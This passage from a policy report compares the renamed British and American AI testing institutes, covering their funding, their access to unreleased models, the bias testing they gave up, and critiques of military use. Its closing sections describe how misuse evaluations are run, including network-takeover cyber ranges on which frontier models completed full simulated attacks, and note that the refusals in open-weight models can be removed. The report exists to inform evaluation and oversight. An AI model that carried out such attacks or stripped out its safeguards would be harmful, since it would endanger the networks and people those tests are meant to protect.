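That suspicion was common when Kyle renamed the institute. Cronica Web's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad ‘despierta’*, a Spanish-language copy of a press report from that week, contrasts cooperation on security with a "woke" emphasis on safety. It also recounts Elon Musk's worry that an AI designed to pursue inclusion at all costs might decide there were too many men in power and execute them. An institute that published a study in February 2025 on whether a model treats two groups of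 job applicants equally would have been drawn into the same dispute, even though such a study has little to do with Musk's fear. Theிnstitute's chemists and hackers would have gained nothing from the study.

But leaving bias out was also a political choice. According to the same report, officials described Britain's recent decisions on AI as part of a wider strategy at a time when Trump was starting a trade war, and some hoped that agreeing with Washington about AI would protect Britain in other areas. This is weak evidence, because the officials are unnamed and the text is a translated copy. If the account is accurate, leaving bias out made the institute less controversial in Washington, but the institute was still just as political.

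Scientists can still be drawn into such disputes under a security mandate, as NIST's plan to measure "foreign political bias" in models shows. A security mandate may also leave decisions with people whom voters can't hold responsible. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the Trump administration was framing model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy, and that this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Kyle wanted elected politicians to settle contested questions, but secrecy makes it difficult for voters to know what those politicians decided and judge them on it.

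### Surviving a change of government

Sunak's Conservative government created the British institute, and Keir Starmer's Labour government kept it. Burnham moved it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 when he broke up the technology department. This brought the institute closer to power, which is unusual for a small research body whose department closes. Burnham also put Narayan in the cabinet that month as its first minister for AI, according to Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026). A Cabinet Office fact sheet announced an AI taskforce at the centre of government, with an adviser to the Prime Minister.

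But the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute when it survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024. Kyle renamed it seven months later. Only Burnham's reorganisation tested the new mandate, and he came from the same party as the ministers who wrote it.

The American case supports this part of the argument better. Lutnick kept a Biden-era institute by giving it tasks that the new administration wanted done. He might have kept it anyway, since officials had reportedly been ready to leave "safety" in its title. But a body openly devoted to fairness would have been much less likely to survive.

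The centre has survived, but its leadership has been unstable. The White House removed Burns in April 2026, and his successor, Fall, resigned within months. By November the centre still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was also its acting director.

### Money and staff

The British institute has £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion, according to UK AISI. The American centre receives $10 million a year. The British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, according to Transformer.

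Estimates of the funding gap range from about sixfold to about eightfold, mainly because they treat a $10 million loan to the centre differently. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. Transformer counted half of it because the centre is to receive it over two years, while the Associated Press counted only the annual $10 million. Neither states which British figure it used, but £66 million, worth about $88 million at the exchange rate in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* from October 2026, comes close to both results.

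| Account | American money counted | Published ratio | Ratio using £66 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, July 2026 | About $15 million, with half the loan | Almost 6 to 1 | 5.9 to 1 |
| Associated Press, November 2026 | $10 million, without the loan | About 8 to 1 | 8.8 to 1 |

The New York Times gives a much larger British figure, £360 million. This is the government's total backing for the institute, so comparing it with one year of American funding is misleading.

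These figures exclude the £120 million that the British government announced in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes it as an "additional" investment for testing new systems, research and developing technical standards. The sum equals almost two years of the institute's current budget. The Treasury did not say over what period the institute will spend it, so the new annual budget and the new gap with the American centre are unknown.

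Ministers justified the money on grounds of security. It was part of a package of about £600 million, whose largest item was £165 million for protection against biological threats. Another £130 million was for finding weaknesses in computer systems and defending them. The government argued that the economy would gain from AI only if infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. Recent events helped their case. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

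This is the best evidence that a security purpose attracts money, but it is not conclusive. The same package included £23 million for an institute that studies how AI affects jobs, productivity and living standards, subjects with little connection to security. The British programme was also well funded from the start, when ministers still called the subject AI safety.

American funding is stronger evidence against the claim. The centre's regular budget is the same as Araujo and colleagues reported in 2024, when the centre had "safety" in its name and a broad mandate.

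Members of Congress have tried to raise the centre's budget. Transformer describes two draft bills: the Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million, and the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give the centre $20 million and write its role into law. The smaller bill could not offer more because a House rule limits how much money a bill may allocate to an agency. Even $20 million would be less than a quarter of the British institute's budget. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so opposition from the companies is probably not the main obstacle.

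A better explanation for the gap may be that the two governments need different things from their testers. The United States has the leading AI companies on its territory and other agencies that can examine their models. Britain has neither advantage to the same degree. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a copy of a Bloomberg report, calls the institute a central part of Britain's attempt to keep a foothold in AI. Good testers give a country in that position one of its few ways to influence technology made elsewhere, whether it calls their work safety or security.

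### Influence over releases

The British institute's influence is hard to measure, but it is well connected. Transformer reports that it contributes to regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Beaumont's agency. Leung advised the Prime Minister on AI while she was the institute's chief technology officer. The UK government says the institute's findings feed into its daily contact with AI companies and "national security partners".

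The AI Safety Institute was already working with national security agencies before it was renamed. *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (Markson, 2024) lists it as a partner in that laboratory in November 2024, alongside GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre and Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. When Kyle announced the new name, Hogarth accurately described a "deepening partnership with the national security community", according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*.

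In the United States, the security mandate should have given the centre its greatest influence in 2026. Officials worried about what new models could do to computer networks, and the centre's job was to test for that. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the interest in testing as a sharp change for an administration that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails.

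The two largest decisions that summer largely bypassed the centre. The Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and Semafor reported that the administration had blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced systems. In June, two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

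In Transformer's account, the centre played only a minor part in these decisions, although it belongs to the Department of Commerce. Fall received a briefing on the technical capabilities involved in the Anthropic case, and his staff seem to have run tests a few days before access ended. But the people who fought over the outcome included White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. The centre's evaluations seem to have had little effect on them.

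A White House official disputed that the government was making such decisions, telling Quartz (2026) that the administration does not approve releases and that their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". By contrast, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described an administration that was dictating which companies could use new models. Quartz reported that OpenAI accepted a list of GPT-5.6 users chosen by the government only after federal officials had pressed it to delay. OpenAI may have been legally free to refuse the list, but it had good reason to accept.

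These events suggest a flaw in the argument that a security mandate brings influence. When a subject becomes a matter of national security, more powerful people take an interest in it and may push aside the small technical office that worked on it first. The British institute has not faced a comparable test, because no frontier company of the same importance is based in Britain. British ministers have therefore had fewer releases to dispute, and nobody knows whether they would follow the institute's advice if a large domestic industry opposed it.

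Two former officials told the Associated Press in autumn 2026 that staff at the American centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that political officials could change or mute its findings to please the industry, and the centre had already stopped publishing its reports. Both groups may be right, because an office closer to the president can be heard more easily but loses some of its freedom to disagree.

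### Which country tests first

Access to AI models was the British institute's clearest success until September 2026. In April it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

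On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before letting partners have the models. The official gave the companies' nationality as a reason and added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

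A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In public, the British government neither accepted nor criticised the request. It said that the institute was still working closely with the American government and both companies, and that "no country can tackle" the risks from AI "alone". The White House and the companies did not immediately reply to Reuters' questions, according to the agency's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

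Anthropic had already not given the institute one model, Mythos 5.1. The company said the model was available only to a set of American organisations while it worked with the government to widen access. In a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, de Zoete acknowledged that the institute had not received the model but said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). The two companies had launched three more models on 22 September, two days before the Politico report (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

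The White House had asked to review the model first and had not banned British testing. But the order matters a great deal when a company is in a hurry. If the American review lasts until the day of release, the British institute can't test the model beforehand, and the developer has less reason to wait for its advice on safeguards.

The request also follows naturally from treating tests as a matter of national security. If a new model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations and banks, the first government to have it can look for those flaws in its own systems and repair them. Until it has finished, anyone else with the model could find the same flaws and exploit them. A cautious government would therefore keep the model even from allies for a while, since an ally may have spies in its networks or hackers of its own. Export controls work on the same principle, and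 under them the state decides whether a powerful model can be given to a foreign agency.

The reasoning is different if a test is meant to find out whether a model is safe for its users. A second laboratory may catch a fault that the first one missed, and both countries benefit when the developer fixes it. Nobody loses by letting the ally start early. The same tests can serve both purposes, so the restriction depends less on what the testers do than on how much officials value early access.

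Britain reasons the same way when it has the chance. Narayan said in October that he wanted the country to be one of the hardest in the world to attack with AI. Two government pilots had used frontier models to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in the government's own systems, and officials were trying to fix such weaknesses faster. Sunak had originally argued for the institute partly on the grounds that only governments can assess risks to national security. If that is true, the American government is entitled to assess its own risks first, and its jurisdiction over the companies gives it an advantage in doing so.

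On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request (Reuters, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report and the reversal. According to the Telegraph, Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

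This gives some support to the argument for a security mandate, since a university laboratory would not have had the backing of a cabinet minister and a king. But British ministers had to ask a foreign government for something that the companies had previously given the institute directly. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the agreement would last, he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

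The extra £120 million does not solve this problem, because it pays for more testers but cannot oblige an American company to send them a model. The same spending package also depends on up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for biosecurity work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should rely less on early access and do more research on subjects such as verification methods and ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. Most of that work would not require an unreleased model, so Britain could continue it even if the US government changed its position again.

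## The argument that a security mandate leaves some harms untested

Critics of the renamings make two separate claims. The first is that the only public testers with early access to frontier models no longer test for discrimination, loss of privacy and similar harms. The second is that military and security uses of AI are themselves unsafe, and that officials accept weaker evidence for a system when its purpose is national security. A government could answer the first claim by adding a team on bias to its institute, but that would not answer the second, which concerns how much evidence anyone should demand before relying on a model.

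### What the critics said

The Ada Lovelace Institute made the British case for the first claim in February 2025, in a response that UKAuthority printed at length. Michael Birtwistle accepted that dealing with national security risks is "an essential duty of any government" and called fast action on criminal misuse laudable. But he objected to what the government had removed, saying that people still needed AI in Britain to be safe and trustworthy, and still needed to understand its effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. He cited the International AI Safety Report's finding that AI systems can amplify social and political biases and cause concrete harm. Kyle cited the same report for a different danger, the risks from the models themselves.

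Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, said that if ministers ignored what data goes into models, they would leave those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms. The technology department replied that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025). That fairly describes the institute's testing from early 2024, but not its 2023 mandate. The Center for Data Innovation, which had wanted the institute to promote AI adoption, also saw little change of direction and accused the government of "doubling down" on an existing focus on narrow risks, according to ITIF.

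In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) described a US shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. They conceded that security work is well documented and measurable, but thought it could be narrow. They wanted the centre to give equal weight to national security, public safety and innovation, preserve long-term safety research, and let academics and the wider public help set standards.

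Carvão and colleagues supported this with an analysis of 10,068 public comments on the planned AI Action Plan. By their count, 41% of submissions from large technology companies favoured faster development with few restrictions, while close to 94% of those from civil society focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety. The second figure is less striking than it looks, because commenters choose to take part and few civil society groups would fall outside so broad a category. The analysis shows that organised groups wanted more than security, but it isn't evidence of what the public at large wanted.

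They also point to OpenAI's March 2025 suggestion that the administration reimagine the institute as a "single, efficient 'front door'" to the government. Three months later, Lutnick made the centre industry's primary point of contact for testing. He may have reached the idea independently, but he gave a leading company something close to what it had asked for and gave civil society groups no comparable role.

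### Where Britain sent the work on bias

When the British institute was renamed, Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias in AI and had no answer when his article appeared. Ten days later, Kyle answered Onwurah by pointing to the Fairness Innovation Challenge and his department's work on AI assurance.

The challenge, a grant competition, ended in March 2025, the month after Kyle cited it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had launched it in 2023 and spent just over £465,000 on four projects, according to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). That is about 0.7% of what the institute now receives in a year.

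| Project | System examined | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Open University | A system that predicts students' progress and alerts their tutors | Gender and disability bias, at levels that varied between modules |
| Alan Turing Institute | FinBERT, which judges the sentiment of financial text | No significant gap between the Global North and South, but inconsistent results on real news |
| King's College London | Foresight, which forecasts diagnoses, in a pilot to predict cardiac arrest | Worse performance for patients with short records, including younger ones; gender disparities in the training data |
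| Coefficient Systems and Bays Consulting | Nine large language models, asked to rank CVs | Racial and gender bias that varied with the job |

The first three projects examined specialised systems far from the frontier. Only the fourth may have included frontier models, and DSIT does not name the nine models the team tested. The two firms did the work on a grant of £100,000, according to ACE (2024), a Home Office unit that had brought them together, which is less than the institute can pay one researcher for a year.

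The projects were still useful. The King's team redesigned the Foresight model so that its performance stayed stable for patients with little documentation, and Coefficient published an open-source toolkit for developers to test their own recruitment software. DSIT concluded that bias "can be a real issue in many AI systems currently in use". It called the lessons a foundation for future work but did not announce another round of grants.

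The assurance programme has lasted longer, but most of it aims to build an industry. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the British market, worth about £1 billion a year. The department promised an £11 million innovation fund and a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics and work out what skills assurers need. Some firms in this market test for bias. The British Standards Institution, for example, offers audits that use an international standard for assessing bias in AI systems. But an audit happens only if someone pays for it, and DSIT said its plans did not cover certifying AI products.

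Assurers also lack the access to AI systems that makes the institute valuable. They told DSIT that they could not get enough information about the systems they were supposed to check, because clients worried about trade secrets or did not see the risks. A firm that struggles to get information from its own client is unlikely to get an unreleased model from OpenAI. DSIT asked the consortium to map what information assurers need, as a basis for later guidelines.

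Much of the fund may already have gone to one recipient. In January 2026 the government gave £10.5 million to the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, for a new centre that *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) calls a central pillar of the fund. If the whole grant came from the £11 million fund, only £500,000 is left for other recipients. *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (OECD, 2026) still listed the fund as active in July. It describes support for new ways of checking highly capable systems, alongside the AI Security Institute's work on security risks, but does not mention bias or discrimination.

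The consortium was also still at work in September 2026, two months after Burnham abolished DSIT. techUK's *One year on* (2026) says that BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs it. techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* says that the AI Security Institute and the National Physical Laboratory anchor the consortium's work on innovation and measurement. Kyle had presented assurance as the way others would deal with bias, so the institute is now helping with the programme that was meant to cover what it left out. This could give assurers better methods, but it does not give them the institute's access to models.

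### What the regulators can do

Britain also has regulators with legal duties on discrimination and privacy. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) oversees equality law, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) oversees data protection. A witness told Parliament's human rights committee that these laws apply equally to decisions made by AI and by older statistical methods such as linear regression. The witness added that the institute complements the regulators with a deeper understanding of models before deployment (UK Parliament). But the institute has been told to focus on issues other than discrimination, so it has little understanding of discrimination by models to pass on to the regulators.

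Both regulators advised the four teams in the Fairness Innovation Challenge and described the experience in DSIT's report, but neither mentioned testing a frontier model. The EHRC said it had wanted to develop its own understanding of bias in AI and would now concentrate on areas where the risk is greatest and where it can make a difference. The ICO stressed that developers must plan for data protection when they design a system.

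The two regulators are better placed to judge how an organisation uses AI than what a new model tends to do. An employer that discriminates breaks the law whatever software it uses, and a regulator can act against it without understanding the model's weights. But the regulator usually learns of the problem after the employer has turned people away. In February 2026, both regulators gave evidence to an inquiry by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, alongside the communications regulator Ofcom (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). Expert witnesses told the same inquiry that Britain's "deregulatory" approach would fail to deal with harms that AI can spread at scale, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*.

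### The American gap

Lutnick did not say which federal body, if any, should take over work on discrimination. NIST's consortium has a group on "bias effects", but it serves intelligence analysts. The administration itself is interested in political bias. No public document assigns a federal body to test frontier models for unfair treatment of ordinary people.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces the law against discrimination at work. It investigates employers, mostly after complaints, and has no part in testing models before release. It is also now less able to act on AI, because in April 2025 Trump signed an order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases. In these cases, a practice harms one group more than another and nobody has to prove intent. Complaints about a biased model will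 often take this form, because an employer may not have meant to discriminate and may not know why the model ranked people as it did.

### A model that ranks job applicants

A tester needs no secret knowledge to find out whether a frontier model ranks equally qualified job applicants differently according to the ethnicity their names suggest. The Coefficient team generated eight almost identical CVs for each of four jobs, changed only the names, and had every model rank them 200 times per job. A fair model should put each candidate first about 25 times. If it put one group's candidate first 40 times and another's 10 times, the second group's success rate would be a quarter of the first's. The team averaged such ratios, called disparate impact ratios, to compare the models.

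The results were mixed. For a job in human resources, one model favoured black candidates over other races and women over men. For a job as a senior software engineer, it favoured Asian candidates and men. Academics have also found mixed results. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious CVs and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged black men. In another study, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models*, the models rated women and people of colour above white men. The researchers warned against taking this for fairness, since it might come from overcorrection in training. They also found that a ratio widely used by auditors was too imprecise for firm conclusions, and instead used experiments that change only the applicant's apparent identity.

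Developers have since replaced the models tested in the VoxDev experiment, and the results varied so much that they are a poor basis for predicting how the newer models behave. Someone would have to repeat the test for each new model, and preferably for each kind of job.

In Britain, the developer could run that test before release. The AI Security Institute could also run it, since it often has the model by then, but it has been told not to focus on bias. After release, academics could run it, or an assurance firm if the employer hired one. The EHRC or the ICO could investigate the employer. A rejected applicant could bring a claim, but would first have to discover that a model had ranked the CVs. According to DSIT's report, many commercial tools are "black boxes" whose decisions are hard to explain or challenge.

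In the United States, the developer and the federal centre are again the most likely to have access to the model before release. The centre's agreements are for national security testing, which doesn't include checking whether a model ranks job applicants unfairly. Academics can test the model once it is public. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias, but the rule applies only in that city and covers the employer's tool rather than the model itself. The applicant can complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which may give little priority to a case without evidence that the discrimination was intentional.

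The example supports the critics only in part. They are broadly right that a security mandate removes the only tester with privileged access, because no other public body in either country is known to receive unreleased frontier models for discrimination tests. But hiring bias is one of the easier harms to test from outside, and academics and a £100,000 project have done it. The institute would have more influence and could report faults earlier. A developer that hears of a fault before release can still change the model's training, whereas an academic's results may appear after thousands of employers have adopted the model.

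Privacy is a harder case because the evidence is often inside the company. In 2023 the British government expected the institute to study some societal harms through usage data, which outsiders rarely see. Some privacy risks can still count as security risks, so a security tester has reason to check whether an attacker can extract personal records from a model's training data. But a company may harm just as many people by quietly keeping what users confide for purposes they did not expect, and a security tester would have no attacker to study.

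### The social research that continued

The British institute kept studying how AI affects people, most visibly in work on persuasion. In December 2025 the journal *Science* published *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, a team that included institute researchers. In three experiments with 76,977 participants in Britain, they measured how far conversations with 19 language models shifted people's opinions on 707 political issues. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims the models made.

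Training a model specifically to persuade increased the size of its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions increased it by up to 27%. These figures are not shares of people who changed their minds. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models made less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive worked mainly by getting them to give more information, but they also made that information less accurate.

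*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint that the institute and the University of Oxford released in June 2026, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because giving money costs people something, unlike reporting a new opinion in a survey.

This research counts against the critics who thought the institute had stopped studying harms to society altogether. Research on persuasion is easy to defend as security work because persuasion can be a form of misuse, as when a foreign state runs a campaign to influence voters. But the experiments measure how conversations affect people whether or not anyone has a hostile purpose, and a company that trains its chatbot to sell things could use the same methods.

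The studies also weaken Kyle's reason for excluding bias, because institute researchers did not judge which opinions were correct when they measured how well AI systems could change people's minds on hundreds of political issues.

### The objection to military use

AI Now had a different concern. In her statement on the renaming, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, welcomed the possibility that the institute would examine the risks of frontier AI in defence, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would give these systems a clean bill of health too early. She said adversaries can exploit weaknesses in frontier models and extract sensitive data the models may have been trained on. She wanted independent evaluations insulated from industry partnerships. The government had announced the Anthropic agreement and the institute's new name together that same day.

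*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) set out the full argument two months later. It starts with an engineering distinction between a risk tolerance, which is how much risk a society is willing to bear, and a risk threshold, which is the level above which someone must act. Experts can estimate how often a reactor will fail, but they can't derive from this how many deaths are acceptable. Chauncey Starr, who helped found modern risk analysis after working on the atomic bomb, thought that in a democracy the public and its representatives should make this second judgment. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit comparable to the risks people accept in everyday life, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people.

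Engineers then have to show that a particular system stays within the agreed limit. They may do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a defined use in a defined environment. They can also grade a protective function by how often it fails when needed. On the scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, a function at the lowest of four levels may fail at most once in every 10 times it is needed, and one at the highest level at most once in every 10,000.

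Evaluations of frontier models show what a model can do in a set of tasks, or that a red team got past its safeguards, but they rarely measure how often it will fail in a specific job. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements rather than vehicles in general. A commander could therefore learn very little from a high score on general tests about whether the model can identify targets from intercepted phone calls in Arabic.

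They argue that the language of an arms race with China encourages officials to skip this step, because it makes speed a measure of national strength and makes reliability look like an obstacle. Their main example is the US Defense Department's Task Force Lima, which was set up to create an evaluation framework for generative AI but took what they call a "capabilities evaluation" approach and ended with a new unit for rapid experimentation. They also point to Israel's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza, where errors in transcription and translation can feed into later decisions. They fear that low military standards will spread to civilian uses such as policing and energy, because the military and civilian sectors borrow standards from each other.

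Khlaaf and Myers West mention the British institute only briefly, as an example of a government taking a similar approach to Task Force Lima's. They cite the press release on the renaming and an institute post on safety cases from August 2024. The post predates the new name, so the institute was already using the method they object to when it was still the AI Safety Institute. They cite no case in which a ministry treated the institute's results as proof that a weapon or a targeting system was fit for use. The institute has also refused from the start to declare any system safe. A military buyer could still misread its reports as proof of fitness, particularly if the full results were secret.

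Changing the name back would not satisfy them either. In much of their paper, they attack how AI companies and researchers use the word "safety". They argue that using "AI safety" to mean a model's abilities or its alignment has stripped the term of its engineering meaning, which made it easier for Vance to dismiss safety as hand-wringing. On this point they disagree with Birtwistle and with Carvão and colleagues, who saw value in the older mandate.

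Part of the argument is out of date. In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West treated many claims about dangerous capabilities as speculative. Since then, models have become much better at attacking networks and finding software flaws, so testers who look for these abilities are now studying something real. But a model that is good at finding software flaws can still be unreliable at choosing targets, so these gains do not resolve the objection about proof.

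The history in the paper also complicates the claim that security language lowers standards. Starr's generation set strict limits for nuclear power during an arms race with the Soviet Union, and Khlaaf and Myers West want today's armed forces to apply their existing, demanding engineering standards. National security is compatible with a high standard of proof if someone other than the developer sets the limit and the system has to meet it under real conditions of use. Neither the British institute nor the American centre is responsible for setting such limits, and their published tests do not show whether anyone else in government has set them.

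## Testing for misuse under a security mandate

Both governments made misuse a priority when they renamed their institutes, so the security mandate should have changed misuse testing the most. British tests of hacking ability have become much more demanding since then, mainly because the models have improved. The American centre has also published detailed results, but its main reports have covered Chinese models.

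### How a misuse evaluation works

Nobody can find out whether a model would help attack a hospital by letting it try. Testers build up indirect evidence instead, in six steps:

1. They name the act they fear, such as a criminal taking over a company's network or a novice producing a dangerous virus.
2. They choose safe tasks that stand for parts of that act. One example in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. The model gets a flawed copy of V8 and has to build the most powerful attack it can.
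3. They try to get the model's best effort, by giving it tools and a large budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.
4. They compare the result with what people can do without the model.
5. They turn on the safeguards and measure how much harmful help still gets through, with and without jailbreaks.
6. They judge how much likelier the feared act has become in the real world.

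Testers usually need the developer's cooperation to get a model's best effort, because the company's filters hide what the model can do. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to give CAISI versions with few or no guardrails, and Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI measured the abilities of three American models using versions without the companies' filters. These versions still had the refusals that developers had trained into them, so even those scores may be slightly low.

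Judging real risk is the hardest step, because an attacker has to want to commit the crime, find the money and equipment, and escape the police, and no benchmark measures any of that. Misuse tests also cover only harm that someone has asked for. A model that attacks a system without being asked is a different problem, loss of control.

### Simulated cyberattacks

The British institute's shorter hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level ones. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

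These challenges test single skills, but a real intruder has to combine many. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with planted weaknesses. The 32-step attack on a corporate network, called The Last Ones, takes place on a range with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

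A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower focuses on industrial control systems, and the earlier version had failed to finish it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

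### What ten attempts can prove

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a model succeeds in three of them, the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in only about 2.5% of sets of ten attempts, and one with a true rate of 65% would succeed three times or fewer equally rarely.

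| Model | Completed attempts on The Last Ones | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence that the newer version of Mythos was better at this attack. The ranges for the two versions overlap a great deal, and if the versions were equally good, chance alone would divide their nine successes in 20 attempts at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes an improvement more plausible.

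AISI would need 40 to 50 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full-length attempt with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, so 50 would cost about $4,250. Mythos may cost more to run, and the testers may have had little time with it, but the cost of a more precise answer looks modest for an institute with £66 million a year.

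For some decisions, such as whether to warn companies, a government doesn't need to know if the model's success rate is 30% or 60%. Even one completed attempt would have proved that the model can carry out the whole attack without human help, and an attacker can keep trying until one works.

AISI was cautious about how closely its simulated networks, called ranges, resemble real ones. The ranges had no defenders watching for intruders and few of the usual defensive tools, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. It planned new ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time. It has also taken a first step outside simulations by asking models to look for configuration mistakes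 in its own research platform (AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*). That exercise tests how well models help defenders, though attackers look for the same mistakes.

### The pace of improvement

AISI estimates the pace of progress from a larger set of short tasks. It calculates a model's time horizon, defined here as how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

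The February estimate is fairly stable, since leaving out any single model moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the set is now too easy to measure the limits of the model's abilities.

The institute also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, compared with up to 100 million on the ranges. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable over time, but these figures understate what a determined attacker could get from the same model.

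### Open-weight models

The safeguards on Mythos or GPT-5.5 work only while the developer controls access. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the refusals and run a private copy, and the company can't withdraw that copy. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up.

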